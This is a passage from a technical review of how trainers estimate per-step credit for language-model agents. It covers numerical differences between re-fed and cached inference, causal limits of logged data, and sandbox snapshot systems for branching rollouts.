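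The noise in each estimate still followed the variance formula, so the ten-agent result is not evidence that re-feeding failed. But the reference values also came from re-fed text, as in VinePPO's test of value networks, so an error common to all re-runs would not have shown up.

### What re-feeding changes inside the model

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compares re-feeding with the model's state during the original run. As a language model writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them for the next token. In the original run, the model added the tokens it wrote to the cache as it wrote each one, but when a trainer re-feeds the text to the model with an empty cache, the model processes many tokens at once.

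The two procedures are mathematically equivalent, but computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example: adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, while subtracting first gives 0.1. Kernels, the programs that do these sums on a graphics processor, change the order to suit the amount of work. A model's output can therefore depend on how many other requests the server is handling and how much of the text is already in the cache.

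These differences are usually tiny, but they can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally likely. Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always selecting the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City.

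Matteson tested how much this affects credit estimates on GSM8K problems, looking only at tokens where the model's two top candidates were close in probability. The estimate at each token was the success rate of $K$ continuations after the chosen token minus the success rate of $K$ continuations after the best alternative. Matteson computed every estimate three times:

1. The first pass resumed from the KV cache that the original run had left in memory.
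2. The second pass repeated the same requests, again from the cache. Its disagreement with the first pass gives the noise floor, the amount by which two nominally identical measurements differ.
3. The third pass cleared the cache and re-fed the text.

All three passes used the same random seeds, so with identical arithmetic they would have given identical results. Matteson counted how often the sign of the estimate (positive, zero or negative) differed from the first pass, at tokens where at least one pass gave a non-zero estimate. The first four rows below use Qwen2.5-7B, the fifth uses a version of that model trained with GRPO, and the sixth uses Phi-4-mini, a smaller model from a different family. The last two columns are about the selection of important tokens.

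| Set-up | Sign changes, re-feeding | Noise floor | Excess (points) | Selection overlap, re-feeding | Selection overlap, second cached pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $K=4$ | 33.8% | 15.1% | 18.7 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| $K=8$ | 35.7% | 10.4% | 25.3 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| $K=16$ | 36.8% | 23.0% | 13.8 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| $K=1$, most likely tokens only | 40.2% | 13.8% | 26.5 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| GRPO-trained, $K=4$ | 35.4% | 9.1% | 26.3 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
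| Phi-4-mini, $K=4$ | 48.6% | 20.8% | 27.8 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

Re-feeding changed the sign 14 to 28 percentage points more often than the noise floor of 9 to 23%. Among tokens where the first pass gave a non-zero estimate, the excess was 7 to 21 points. Most of the changes were between zero and a small positive or negative value. With four continuations on each side, a single changed answer can move an estimate from 0 to 0.25. Reversals between positive and negative occurred at 0.5 to 6.2% of the tokens, compared with 0 to 5.9% between the two cached passes.

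In the main set-up, re-feeding shifted the credit estimates by an average of −0.011, which is close to zero (95% interval −0.029 to +0.006). This small average shift matters more for training than the high rate of sign changes, because a trainer draws new random numbers for each set of rollouts anyway. If both tokens led to a correct answer half the time, two fresh sets of four continuations would disagree in sign at about 70% of the tokens where either estimate was non-zero. The numerical differences affect the estimates much as changing some of the random seeds would, which methods that average over many steps can tolerate.

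Methods that pick out individual tokens are more vulnerable. Some researchers look for "critical tokens", the few that decide whether a solution succeeds, and train only on those. Matteson imitated this by selecting tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5 in either direction. The overlap in the table is the number of tokens in both selections divided by the number in either. For Phi-4-mini, the overlap was 0.34 after re-feeding, but only 0.63 even between the two cached passes. Whenever two selections disagreed about a token, at least one of its estimates was no more than one changed answer away from the threshold. The overlap was much higher with 16 continuations than with four.

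Matteson's study covers one kind of maths problem and one version of vLLM, a program for running language models. It includes only one re-feeding pass, so it cannot show how much estimates vary between such passes. The excess also combines the effects of the recomputed cache and the different mix of requests the server handles while recomputing it.

### Is the error really random?

*The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) argues that the numerical difference is systematic. The paper compares normal generation from a cache with generation that recomputes the entire text for every new token, using three models and 16-bit arithmetic. The outputs diverged every time, and accuracy on GSM8K was higher with the cache in eight of nine conditions. With 32-bit arithmetic, both methods produced the same tokens.

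This is a harsher comparison than re-feeding, which rebuilds the cache once and then uses it normally. Chodavarapu and Xu also capped answers at 128 tokens, although according to Zhang's figures, a grade-school problem usually takes at least 200. Still, Matteson's near-zero average does not rule out a bias from re-feeding, because it measures the difference between two re-fed branches, and a bias that affected both equally would cancel out. Such a bias would mostly cancel in VinePPO too, except at the last step, where the method subtracts a re-fed estimate from the original run's actual reward.

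Matteson's objection applied to an earlier version of C3, which claimed that text alone could restore any decision point exactly. In the current version, Chen and colleagues explain that they define reliability on final rewards because Matteson found that the perturbation is nearly zero on average. Under that definition, numerical variation between continuations counts as part of the measured noise. They also define exactness in terms of probability distributions, so a re-run can satisfy it without matching the original bit for bit.

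C3 has another advantage here because it replaces whole messages. Each later agent reads a newly assembled prompt in both the original run and the re-run, so the trainer doesn't need to restore the cache for a half-finished message. Differences in server load remain, but whether text is cached or re-fed matters much less than it does for Matteson's single tokens.

### Removing the numerical noise

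A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same output whatever other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by fixing the order of additions for each token, regardless of batch size or how much of the text was already cached. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Matteson then repeated the three passes with vLLM's batch-invariant kernels. All 395 estimates, 106 of them nonzero, were the same in every pass, and every pass selected the same tokens. This is strong evidence that the numerical differences caused the disagreement, although it comes from one model and ten problems.

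Deterministic inference is slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to one kernel. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for deterministic output can cut a server's throughput by 56%, because every other request in the batch has to use the slower kernels too. That is a serious problem for a public service, but less so for a trainer who runs all the rollouts and can decide whether the extra time is worthwhile. *CoRun* (2026) proposes padding batches to a repeatable size so that a server can keep using most of its faster kernels. According to vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance*, a trainer can turn the feature on with one setting, but it is still in beta and may reduce performance.

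Trainers can also resume from the original cache while it is still in memory. Some may already do so unknowingly, because vLLM can automatically reuse the cache when a program re-feeds the text during the same session. Resuming from the cache is what Matteson recommends where batch-invariant kernels are unavailable. Matteson discloses an interest as the developer of a tool for saving such caches, though the experiments did not use it, and also advises researchers to report a noise floor, which takes only one more batch of requests.

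None of these measures reduces ordinary sampling error. To reduce it, *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) gives the branches the same random numbers after the step under comparison, as TRPO's vine scheme could in a simulator. The method suits agents whose tools are deterministic or return cached results. But Matteson's passes diverged on standard kernels despite sharing seeds, so some of the benefit could be lost.

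Re-feeding the text is good enough for most training on text-only tasks, because the numerical error appears to be mostly noise that averages out over many steps. A trainer who needs to rely on individual estimates can remove the numerical error with batch-invariant kernels, but will still need enough rollouts to distinguish the values of different steps.

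## What goes wrong when the outside world cannot be restored?

Re-feeding restores only text, so Chen and colleagues' guarantee for C3 does not cover the refund case, which also involves a database and a customer. If the trainer cannot branch there, it has only the log of one run and that run's final reward.

### What a single run's reward measures

As in the refund run, a single run gives every state it passes through the same value estimate, its final reward $R$, so every estimated advantage is $R - R = 0$. Each value estimate is unbiased on its own, because the run is one of the ways the policy could have continued from that state.

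The zero is correct as an average over the actions the policy might have taken from that state, because their advantages always average to zero. But it contains no information about the action the agent took.

The value before the email averages over every email the agent might have written, while the value after it averages only over runs that contain this clumsy one. Those runs succeed 70% of the time, so their rewards cannot be used to estimate the value before the email, which is 0.85. For that, the trainer needs a second rollout that starts before the email and lets the policy choose again.

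If $R'$ is the reward of that rollout, the estimate becomes $R - R'$. Its average over runs with this email is 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15, which is correct, but the estimate from a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.58. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for coding agents, makes a similar comparison. According to *Same Luck, Different Choice*, the method copies the environment and compares the original run's reward with that of one sampled alternative.

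Branching also lets the trainer try an action the agent did not choose, such as phoning the customer. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way to answer questions by searching for and reading passages. The reward was 1 only if the answer was right and the supporting evidence was complete. At selected decisions, the trainer restored the tools' state twice, ran the agent's action from one copy and an alternative from the other, and let the same policy finish both. A trained predictor estimated the credit for the other decisions.

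With the same limit on generated tokens, the method scored 56.7% on HotpotQA and 36.8% on MuSiQue, 4.9 and 5.8 points higher than training on ordinary runs alone. Both datasets contain questions that require linked facts. The searches used a deterministic local service with a fixed set of passages for each question, so the trainer could restore all the relevant state.

### Precise estimates of the wrong state

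Suppose the true value of a state is 0.60, but the company's database has since changed, and the policy succeeds only 40% of the time from the state the trainer can restore. After 100 rollouts from the restored state, the 95% interval is about 0.30 to 0.50, which is fairly precise but does not contain the true value.

Ten rollouts would give an interval of about 0.10 to 0.70, wide enough to include 0.60. A thousand would narrow it to between 0.37 and 0.43. The extra rollouts make the trainer more confident in a wrong answer. The average squared error of the estimate shows why:

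$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{V} - 0.60)^2\right] = \underbrace{(0.40 - 0.60)^2}_{\text{restoration}} + \underbrace{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{K}}_{\text{sampling}} = 0.04 + \frac{0.24}{K}$$

The two parts of the error are equal at $K = 6$ rollouts. Beyond that, most of the error comes from the restoration, and more computing cannot bring the total below 0.04.

An advantage is a difference between two values, so its restoration error depends on the errors in both. If the changed database lowers the values before and after the email by the same 0.20, the errors cancel and the estimate is still −0.15. If it lowers only the value before the email, from 0.85 to 0.65, the estimate becomes 0.70 − 0.65 = +0.05, and training will encourage the clumsy email. If each value is off by at most $\delta$, the advantage is off by at most $2\delta$, so to be sure that an advantage of −0.15 keeps its sign, a trainer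 would have to keep the error in each value below 0.075.

### Why the restored state differs

Four things cause most of the problems in a case like the refund. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, measured close equivalents of three of them in five systems that let an agent return to a saved checkpoint after a failure. They ran 347 tasks on each system, restored a random checkpoint from each run and looked for mismatches that could change the task's outcome.

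| Cause | Refund example | Closest failure in Wu and colleagues | Share of 1,735 executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift over time | Staff edit the customer's order overnight | The outside world no longer fits the restored state | 11.4% |
| The run's own lasting effects | The database already shows the refund | An effect persists, but the restored agent has no record of it | 2.3% |
| Unrecorded facts | The log omits files that the script created | The checkpoint omits internal state that later steps need | 67.2% |
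| People who remember | The customer has already read the email | Not measured | |

These rates depend heavily on the tasks, which mostly involved local files, databases and simulated rooms. Few of the tasks had lasting effects on external services, which explains the 2.3%. The rates measure how often a relevant mismatch occurred, not how much it changed the chance of success. In 67.7% of executions, the agent acted materially differently when rerun from the same state. Wu and colleagues count this as a security failure, but a trainer wants rollouts to vary.

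Saving more of the agent's machine helped with only some of these problems. E2B, one of the five systems, saves a machine's files and memory together. It had no failures from missing or inconsistent internal state, but the outside world had still changed in 55 of its 347 executions.

Drift can also affect the saved text, because the meaning of some words depends on when they are read. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state that depended on outside context, including 222 uses of "now". If the refund agent wrote in its notes that the customer is waiting now, that note will be wrong when a trainer resumes the run a week later.

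Even if the trainer goes back immediately, the run's own effects cause a mismatch between the agent's history and the outside world. When the trainer restores the text from before the refund, the history shows no payment but the database does, a combination that never occurred in the original run. The agent may then pay again, or it may find the payment and conclude that the case needs no further work.

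Wu and colleagues built 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and caused a failure between each action and the saving of its record. Recovery went wrong in 90 of the workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first. The agent either repeated an action it had already taken or skipped one it had never taken. Wu and colleagues timed the failures for the worst possible moment, so these figures do not estimate how often recovery goes wrong in normal use.

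Inherited changes can greatly affect success. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix several bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was reset to a correct version each time, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code from earlier work. A trainer who confused these two starting points could misjudge a state's value by more than 0.2.

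Leaving even a small detail out of a snapshot can change how the restored run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp took snapshots of 24 states in a benchmark whose tools fail at random, then had a fixed program, with no language model, continue from each. Five copies of every snapshot, restored with the same random seed, always agreed with each other. But they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the run's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that position removed all the differences.

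Agreement between copies is therefore weak evidence that a restoration is faithful. Copies that share a seed also share their tool failures, so averaging over them does not remove that source of randomness. However, the final grade was the same in all of these tests because the program handled failures well enough to finish. A restored run can take a different path even when its starting state has the same value.

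Text and software are much easier to restore than people, since a customer who has read an email cannot be made to forget it. *The Replay Gap* (2026) re-ran recorded actions in fresh containers, which are isolated software environments, and found one mismatch in 11,702 actions. It compared only the commands' exit codes, so it could have missed some differences in the files. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* needs a local mirror of software packages and a store of recorded web responses to handle steps that use the network.

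### What a restored comparison establishes

If a trainer meets Zhang's condition for comparing two actions, by restoring the same state and treating both branches alike, the comparison has a causal meaning. The average difference in reward is then the effect of taking action $a$ instead of $a'$:

$$\Delta(a, a') = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \mathrm{do}(a), s, \rho\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid \mathrm{do}(a'), s, \rho\right]$$

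Here $\mathrm{do}(a)$ means that the trainer makes the agent take action $a$, and $\rho$ is the protocol, which includes the policy that finishes the task and the way the checker scores it. The effect depends on the protocol, just as a step value depends on the policy. Meng and colleagues likewise treat an action's credit as relative to the available alternatives and the policy that continues the task, so they never call an action necessary in itself.

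The result applies to the state that the trainer restored. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that starting both branches from one restored copy makes the comparison between them valid, but a separate check must connect that copy to the original run. If the copy's database already shows the refund, the trainer will learn which email works better for customers who have their money. That result could be valid but not apply to customers who are still waiting for a refund. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) adds that a fork alone does not prove causation, and that a study must still report its repeats, its assumptions about randomisation and any confounding factors.

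Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose checking restored states with a replay certificate, the measured rate at which continuations from those states agree with an unedited original. For some claims, the continuations must match the original exactly. For an average such as a step value, the outcomes only have to follow the same distribution, within a margin that the researchers set beforehand. None of the earlier methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reports such a certificate.

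Deployment provides only one original outcome for each state, too few to compare distributions state by state. But each outcome is an unbiased draw of the true value, so a trainer can average the gap over many runs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(R_i - \hat{V}(\tilde{s}_i)\right)$$

If restoration is accurate, this average should be close to zero. With true values of 0.60, restored values of 0.40 and eight rollouts from each of 100 runs, its standard error is about 0.05, so a gap of 0.20 would be easy to see. The trainer must choose the states without looking at how the runs ended. The test can miss errors that cancel across runs, and it doesn't cover actions the agent never took in deployment.

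### When the logs leave even the sign unknown

When the outside world cannot be restored, the trainer has only the recorded text, actions and outcomes. Zhang's second result is that these records can be consistent with opposite conclusions about a step's value, however many runs the trainer collects.

In the refund case, suppose that half of all accounts carry a fraud flag, $Z = 1$, which appears on a colleague's screen but not in the log. The colleague sends every flagged case to the billing team and has the agent refund every other case immediately. All the cases end well. The log contains the first three columns below, except the flag. The last two columns show two possible sets of outcomes under the other action.

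| Flag $Z$ | Action taken | Reward | Other action | Its reward if escalation is safer | Its reward if refunding is safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Refund | 1 | Escalate | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Escalate | 1 | Refund | 0 | 1 |
| Average effect of escalating instead of refunding | | | | **+1/2** | **−1/2** |

If escalation is safer, it would succeed in every case, while refunding would fail for flagged accounts and so succeed half the time. The effect of escalating is then 1 − 1/2 = +1/2. If refunding is safer, the success rates swap and the effect is −1/2. Both possibilities produce the same log, in which each action always earns a reward of 1. Comparing the logged averages would therefore give an effect of zero, which is wrong in both cases.

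If the trainer could restore one flagged case and issue the refund, the outcome of that branch would show which column was right. A million more cases would not show this, because the colleague would keep making the same choices.

### When logs are enough

Two assumptions would make it possible to estimate an action's effect from logs. The first is that no unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Statisticians call this sequential ignorability when it applies to a series of decisions:

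$$R(a) \perp A_t \mid h_t \quad \text{for every action } a$$

$R(a)$ is the reward the case would have had under action $a$, and $\perp$ means "is independent of". Given the recorded history $h_t$, the choice of action must carry no further information about how each action would have turned out. The fraud flag breaks this condition. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) observes that research on learning from logged decisions almost always makes this assumption.

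The second assumption, overlap, requires that each action had a real chance of being chosen given that history: $\pi(a \mid h_t) > 0$. If both assumptions hold, the average logged reward after action $a$ estimates its value:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(a) \mid h_t\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid h_t, A_t = a\right]$$

If the colleague had tossed a coin instead of looking at the flag, the logs would have been enough to identify the better action. Adding the flag to the logs afterwards would remove the unrecorded factor, but overlap would fail because nobody had ever refunded a flagged account.

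A language-model agent can satisfy the first assumption more easily than a human can. It chooses by random sampling from its prompt, so if the log contains the whole prompt and identifies the model, nothing else should influence the choice, even if the database and the customer's mood stay hidden. The resulting estimate averages over all the customers who could have produced the same text. That average is appropriate for training because the agent cannot tell those customers apart either.

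Real deployments can break the assumption. A person may approve, edit or take over a step after seeing something outside the log. The company may delete identifying details that the agent had used, or fail to save the documents and memories in its prompt. It may also send difficult customers to a different model without recording why. *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019) studies logs like these, where the decision-maker acted on information that the learner cannot see.

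Overlap is harder to achieve in practice. A model that nearly always writes the same kind of email provides little evidence about any other kind. Even a model that varies its choices usually acts only once from any long history, because two support cases rarely match word for word. A trainer therefore has to either group similar histories and assume that their differences don't matter, or run an experiment. For example, when a refund and a phone call are both acceptable, a company could randomly choose which one to offer each customer at the same stage of a case.

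Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, show that logs can be informative even when part of the state is hidden. Under their assumptions, the estimate converges to the true value as data accumulates, at a rate that depends on the overlap and on how quickly the effects of the system's past fade. The problem is still strictly harder than it would be with full observation. Hu and Wager also estimate the long-run average reward of a whole policy, which is easier to estimate than the value of one email.

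### Reporting what the trainer restored

Zhang's survey lists six conditions that make credit for an agent's steps harder to estimate:

- The recorded history does not determine what can happen next.
- The agent sees only part of the environment.
- The trainer has limited ability to replay a state.
- The agent's actions are of very different kinds, such as a query and a refund.
- Nobody can easily check whether a single step was good.
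- Several agents affect one another's results.

The refund case meets the first five, and the first three are the most relevant to restoration. Two researchers independently applied the list to 42 papers on credit methods and agreed on 88.5% of the judgements. They agreed least often on whether the agent saw only part of its environment, matching in 33 of the 42 papers. If experts reading a finished paper disagree about what was hidden from the agent, its authors probably need to state this more clearly.

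The survey also distinguishes four kinds of evidence: comparisons from restored states, estimates from logs under the two assumptions above, alternative outcomes generated by a model, and scores that only predict success. Any of these may improve training, but Zhang asks researchers to claim no more than their kind of evidence supports. A reporting form, the CA-ID Card, is meant to make this visible.

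For the refund agent's email, the card would identify the step and the alternative email used for comparison. It would list the text as observed, the sandbox as restored, and the database and the customer as hidden. It would also give the source of the alternative outcome (a real re-run, a matched log or a model's prediction), the policy and reward used afterwards, the number of repeats with their uncertainty, and how the credit was used in training. Each entry comes with a test that could prove the claim wrong, such as comparing a substitute with true restored branches on a shared set of cases. No independent researchers have tested the card yet, and it cannot make a hidden state visible, but it does require trainers to disclose when they resume from text alone.

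## Can snapshots of the agent's machine stand in?

The sandbox is the only hidden part of the refund case that the company can easily copy. If a snapshot of it is faithful, a trainer can start as many rollouts from it as the estimate needs.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* defines faithful restoration as forkability. A sandbox is forkable over $h$ actions if any fixed sequence of $h$ actions has the same distribution of results from the restored state as from the original. If this holds to the end of the task, there is no restoration error.

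### What the trainer has to save together

An agent's local state consists of the model's context (the text it reads before choosing an action), the files and the running processes. Suppose the refund agent keeps a Python session open. The session has loaded the customer's twelve payments from a file, and two of the payments are for the same order. The agent deletes the duplicate from both the file and the session, and the trainer later wants to return to the moment before the deletion.

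| What the trainer restores | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Context only | The file and the session both hold eleven payments, with no sign of a double charge |
| Context and files | The file holds twelve payments but the session holds eleven, so the answer depends on where the agent looks |
| Context and processes | The session holds twelve payments, but any new script that reads the file will miss the double charge |
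| Files and processes | Both hold twelve payments, but the context records a deletion that has not happened |
| All three | The original state |

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatches between files and processes in coding agents. Some agent frameworks return to an earlier step by resetting the code with Git, which undoes the edits but does not restore the processes that were running at that step.

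Some systems deliberately restore the environment without resetting the agent's context. *Planarian* (2026) lets the agent remember its failed attempts, which helps it choose a better action next time. That memory would bias a step-value estimate, however, because the original agent did not have it.

Snapshots can also miss small details, such as the random-number state in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's tests. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), a training method for simulated environments, saves both that state and the number of elapsed steps. If an agent is limited to 100 steps and its counter restarts at zero, the restored run gets extra steps and the state looks better than it was. However, each branch still needs fresh random numbers for its rollout.

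### Ways to save a machine

The simplest method is to start a clean machine and run the recorded commands again. It needs little storage, and *The Replay Gap* found that 99.99% of re-executed actions matched in SWE-bench containers. But it takes longer for later steps, and it repeats any effects the commands had on the outside world.

Containers store files in layers, so a snapshot can freeze the current layer and start a new one. This saves the files but not the running processes. Dong and colleagues estimate that saving a Docker container takes between 50 milliseconds and 10 seconds, and that restarting from the snapshot takes 1 to 10 seconds.

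A virtual machine is a complete simulated computer, and a snapshot of one can include its memory and therefore every running process. E2B takes such snapshots with only a brief pause, according to Wu and colleagues, and one snapshot can then start many sandboxes.

Incremental checkpoints save only what has changed since the last one. Dong and colleagues compared several systems on recorded tree searches, in which a coding agent repeatedly returns to earlier points to try something else. The times are averages per operation:

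| Method | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the files and re-execute the actions | 0.31 s, once per run | 14.2 s |
| Copy the files and save the processes | 0.57 s | 0.61 s |
| Firecracker virtual machine, incremental snapshots | 0.65 s | 2.57 s |
| CubeSandbox, virtual machine | 0.84 s | 0.64 s |
| E2B, virtual machine | 1.07 s | 0.42 s |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

Re-executing actions took about half of the 14.2 seconds, and restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took most of the rest. CubeSandbox and E2B spent little time on files. CubeSandbox spent 84% of each save copying the machine's memory, and E2B spent 61% of each restore waiting for the agent's first response.

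### How DeltaBox saves only the changes

In these searches, an average step changed 12.2% of the agent's process memory and about 0.005% of its files. DeltaBox is faster because it avoids copying the rest. It saves a state as follows:

1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the language model's next response, so no command is running.
2. DeltaBox freezes the current layer of files and puts an empty one on top. Later edits go into the new layer, and the frozen one keeps the files as they were.
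3. The agent's process creates a copy of itself, which DeltaBox freezes as a template. The two share memory until one of them changes it, so the copy is quick to make.
4. In the background, a tool called CRIU writes the changed memory to disk as a backup.

To restore the state, DeltaBox stops the current process, switches back to the frozen layers and creates a new process from the template. It gives this process its next command only when both the files and the memory are ready, so the two always come from the same moment. If the template is no longer in memory, DeltaBox uses the backup, and restoring takes 9.29 milliseconds instead of 1.86. Saving takes 10.83 milliseconds but causes no delay, because it happens while the agent is already waiting.

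The templates take up memory, and memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints when old templates were not removed. DeltaBox also does not save the operating system's kernel or files outside the task's code repository, and it does not undo changes on remote services. The evaluation mainly measures speed. The file system passed all 61 correctness checks, but Dong and colleagues did not test whether runs from restored states succeed as often as runs from the original states.

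### When saving the disk is enough

A trainer doesn't need to save the machine's memory if nothing in it has to survive between turns. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training system for long software tasks built on this principle. Each tool call is a shell command that must finish before the agent continues, and the agent may not leave processes running in the background. At the end of a turn, everything that persists is therefore on the disk or in the model's context.

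SPROUT saves the changed parts of the disk and the matching context after every turn. To branch, it starts a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk and reloads the context. The snapshot covers the whole disk, including software the agent installed outside the project folder. SPROUT does not save between the tool calls of a single turn. If the model issues three commands in one message, no context matches the state of the machine after the second.

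*TenonAgent* (2026) sets similar conditions for shutting down a sandbox and rebuilding it from its files. If a task doesn't meet these conditions, for example because it needs a background server, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. The refund agent's task wouldn't meet them either, because it has an open Python session.

Agents that use a graphical desktop also keep programs open, so their snapshots have to include memory. *BunshinRL* (2026) found that each extra copy of a running desktop needs about 1.0 GB of memory with CRIU and 0.5 GB with its own method, which shares unchanged memory between copies. Running eight branches at once would therefore take about 8 GB with CRIU or 4 GB with BunshinRL's method, on top of the memory used by the original.

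### Estimating step values from snapshots

*Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO; He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshots to estimate advantages for individual steps. The policy first completes one run, and the trainer picks the steps where the policy was least certain what to do. The trainer restores the sandbox at each of these steps, samples alternative actions and follows each one to the end of the run. Like C3, BPO scores each action against the average of the alternatives, but it runs only one continuation per action.

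Branching from a shared state removes the noise that comes from earlier steps. Suppose half of a policy's runs reach a state with a value of 0.8 and the other half reach one with a value of 0.2. The final reward has a variance of 0.25 across all runs, but only 0.16 among runs from the same state. By He and colleagues' formula, an advantage computed by comparing four runs has a variance of 0.21 if the runs branch from the same state, instead of 0.33 if they don't.

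On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, BPO solved 29.8%, compared with 25.1% for VinePPO and 24.0% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, BPO scored 67.8%, VinePPO 63.5% and GRPO 62.1%. Thirteen unbranched runs per task reached only 62.4% on WebShop, so running the policy more often does not alone explain the gain there. BPO's theory assumes that a restored state behaves exactly like the original, but He and colleagues do not report testing this.

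Snapshot speed mattered little in these experiments. Saving a SWE-bench container took 1.92 seconds and an average rollout took 182 seconds, so four snapshots added about 4% to the rollout time. Speed matters more in tree search, where the agent may restore a state after every step. In Dong and colleagues' tests, saving and restoring took 41.5% of the total time with E2B and 46.3% with CubeSandbox. Step-value estimation runs a whole continuation after each restore, so DeltaBox's advantage of a second or less saves little time.

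*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* branches from at most four steps per run. It trained only on the 3,472 tasks that gave consistent results over three reruns. The method solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO, but used 321 GPU-hours instead of 188. GRPO reached 36.7% when trained for the same length of time. Filtering for consistency makes the restored states more reliable but removes tasks with unpredictable tools or services, which are common in deployment.

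*Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity* (2026) estimated values by replaying actions rather than using snapshots. Its agents repair faults in computer networks. For each rollout, the researchers rebuilt an emulated network, put the faults back, replayed the recorded actions and let the agent continue. Of the 102 states just before an action, 85 had an estimated value of 0 and 16 had an estimated value of 1. Most actions therefore showed no effect on the agent's chance of success, even though the researchers could restore the network. Continuations took more compute when more of the task was left. One GPU-hour was enough for 618 continuations from late turns but only 17.8 from the first three turns.

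### Branching to find successes

SPROUT uses its snapshots to find successful runs on hard tasks, not to estimate step values. If every attempt at a task fails, GRPO gives each one zero credit and learns nothing from the task. For each task, Liu and colleagues run two attempts from the start and keep three branches from each.

If both attempts fail, the model reads feedback, such as which tests failed, from the verifier, the program that checks the solution. It uses this feedback to choose where to resume and to write the first turn of each branch. It then continues each branch without guidance. The model doesn't see the feedback during training, so that it learns to make the correction unprompted.

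Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B in this way and compared it with GRPO on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task in both cases:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 37.2% | 49.4% | – |
| GRPO | 74.5% | 33.6% | 39.3% | 3.77 hours |
| SPROUT | 84.3% | 40.7% | 64.0% | 2.28 hours |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks, DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench. On those two, SPROUT is better compared with the untrained model, which it beat by 3.5 points on DeepSWE and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench.

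The guidance seems to matter more than the snapshots. In a test without training, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 42.5% of DeepSWE tasks on average in a single attempt and 85.8% with SPROUT. When it resumed from snapshots without a written first turn, it solved 49.6%, although this version also ran fewer branches. When it received only the pass/fail result and none of the verifier's other feedback, it solved 53.1%.

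Success counts from guided branches would overestimate step values, because the policy has no such feedback in ordinary use. If at least one of the two initial attempts succeeds, SPROUT gives the branches no guidance, and the average reward of the three branches from each attempt could serve as a value estimate. But SPROUT compares each run's reward with the average over all eight runs. It also starts four branches from each initial attempt and keeps the first three to finish, which would bias a value estimate if fast and slow runs succeed at different rates.

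### Checking a restored state

*SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) tested how agents recover from mistakes, which required putting many models in exactly the same situation. It used 129 points just after an agent's own error in three simulated environments. One of these, τ²-bench, covers telecom and banking support with a simulated customer.

Before every continuation, Dokme and colleagues' software restores a fresh copy and compares it with the original record. Depending on the environment, it checks tool outputs, database values and hashes, which are short codes that change when the underlying data changes. The model may act only after the copy passes. The simulated customer then responds to what the model does instead of repeating recorded replies. When choosing the points to continue from, the researchers rejected 15 candidates from τ²-bench because they did not restore exactly,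 and kept 38.

This check needs no rollouts, so it takes much less computation than Pakhomov and Nijkamp's replay certificate, which compares whole continuations. In a separate test, Liu and colleagues hashed all the files in an agent's workspace in about 79 milliseconds. However, a check can only detect differences in what it compares, so a hash of the files would not reveal a missing process or a lost random-number state. A trainer therefore still needs some continuations to test whether the copy behaves like the original.

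Runs can also fail for technical reasons after a successful restoration. Of the 5,748 continuations that Dokme and colleagues analysed, 49 had no usable outcome because the server rejected the restored history or the model returned no message. Another 14 had outcomes they could not verify by replay. They counted all 63 as failures to recover and reported them separately. Counting such runs as failures when estimating a step value would make the state look worse than it was, so rerunning them would be better.

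### What deployment would require

The snapshots in these studies come from machines that researchers set up for experiments. To use snapshots from deployment, a company would have to take them during the original run, before it knew which runs would be useful. It could take them for every run or for a random sample of runs.

Snapshot speed matters more in deployment than in training because a user may be waiting. At the average times above, saving a snapshot after each of 100 steps would add 84 seconds with CubeSandbox and 107 seconds with E2B. DeltaBox would do most of the saving while the agent waited for the language model.

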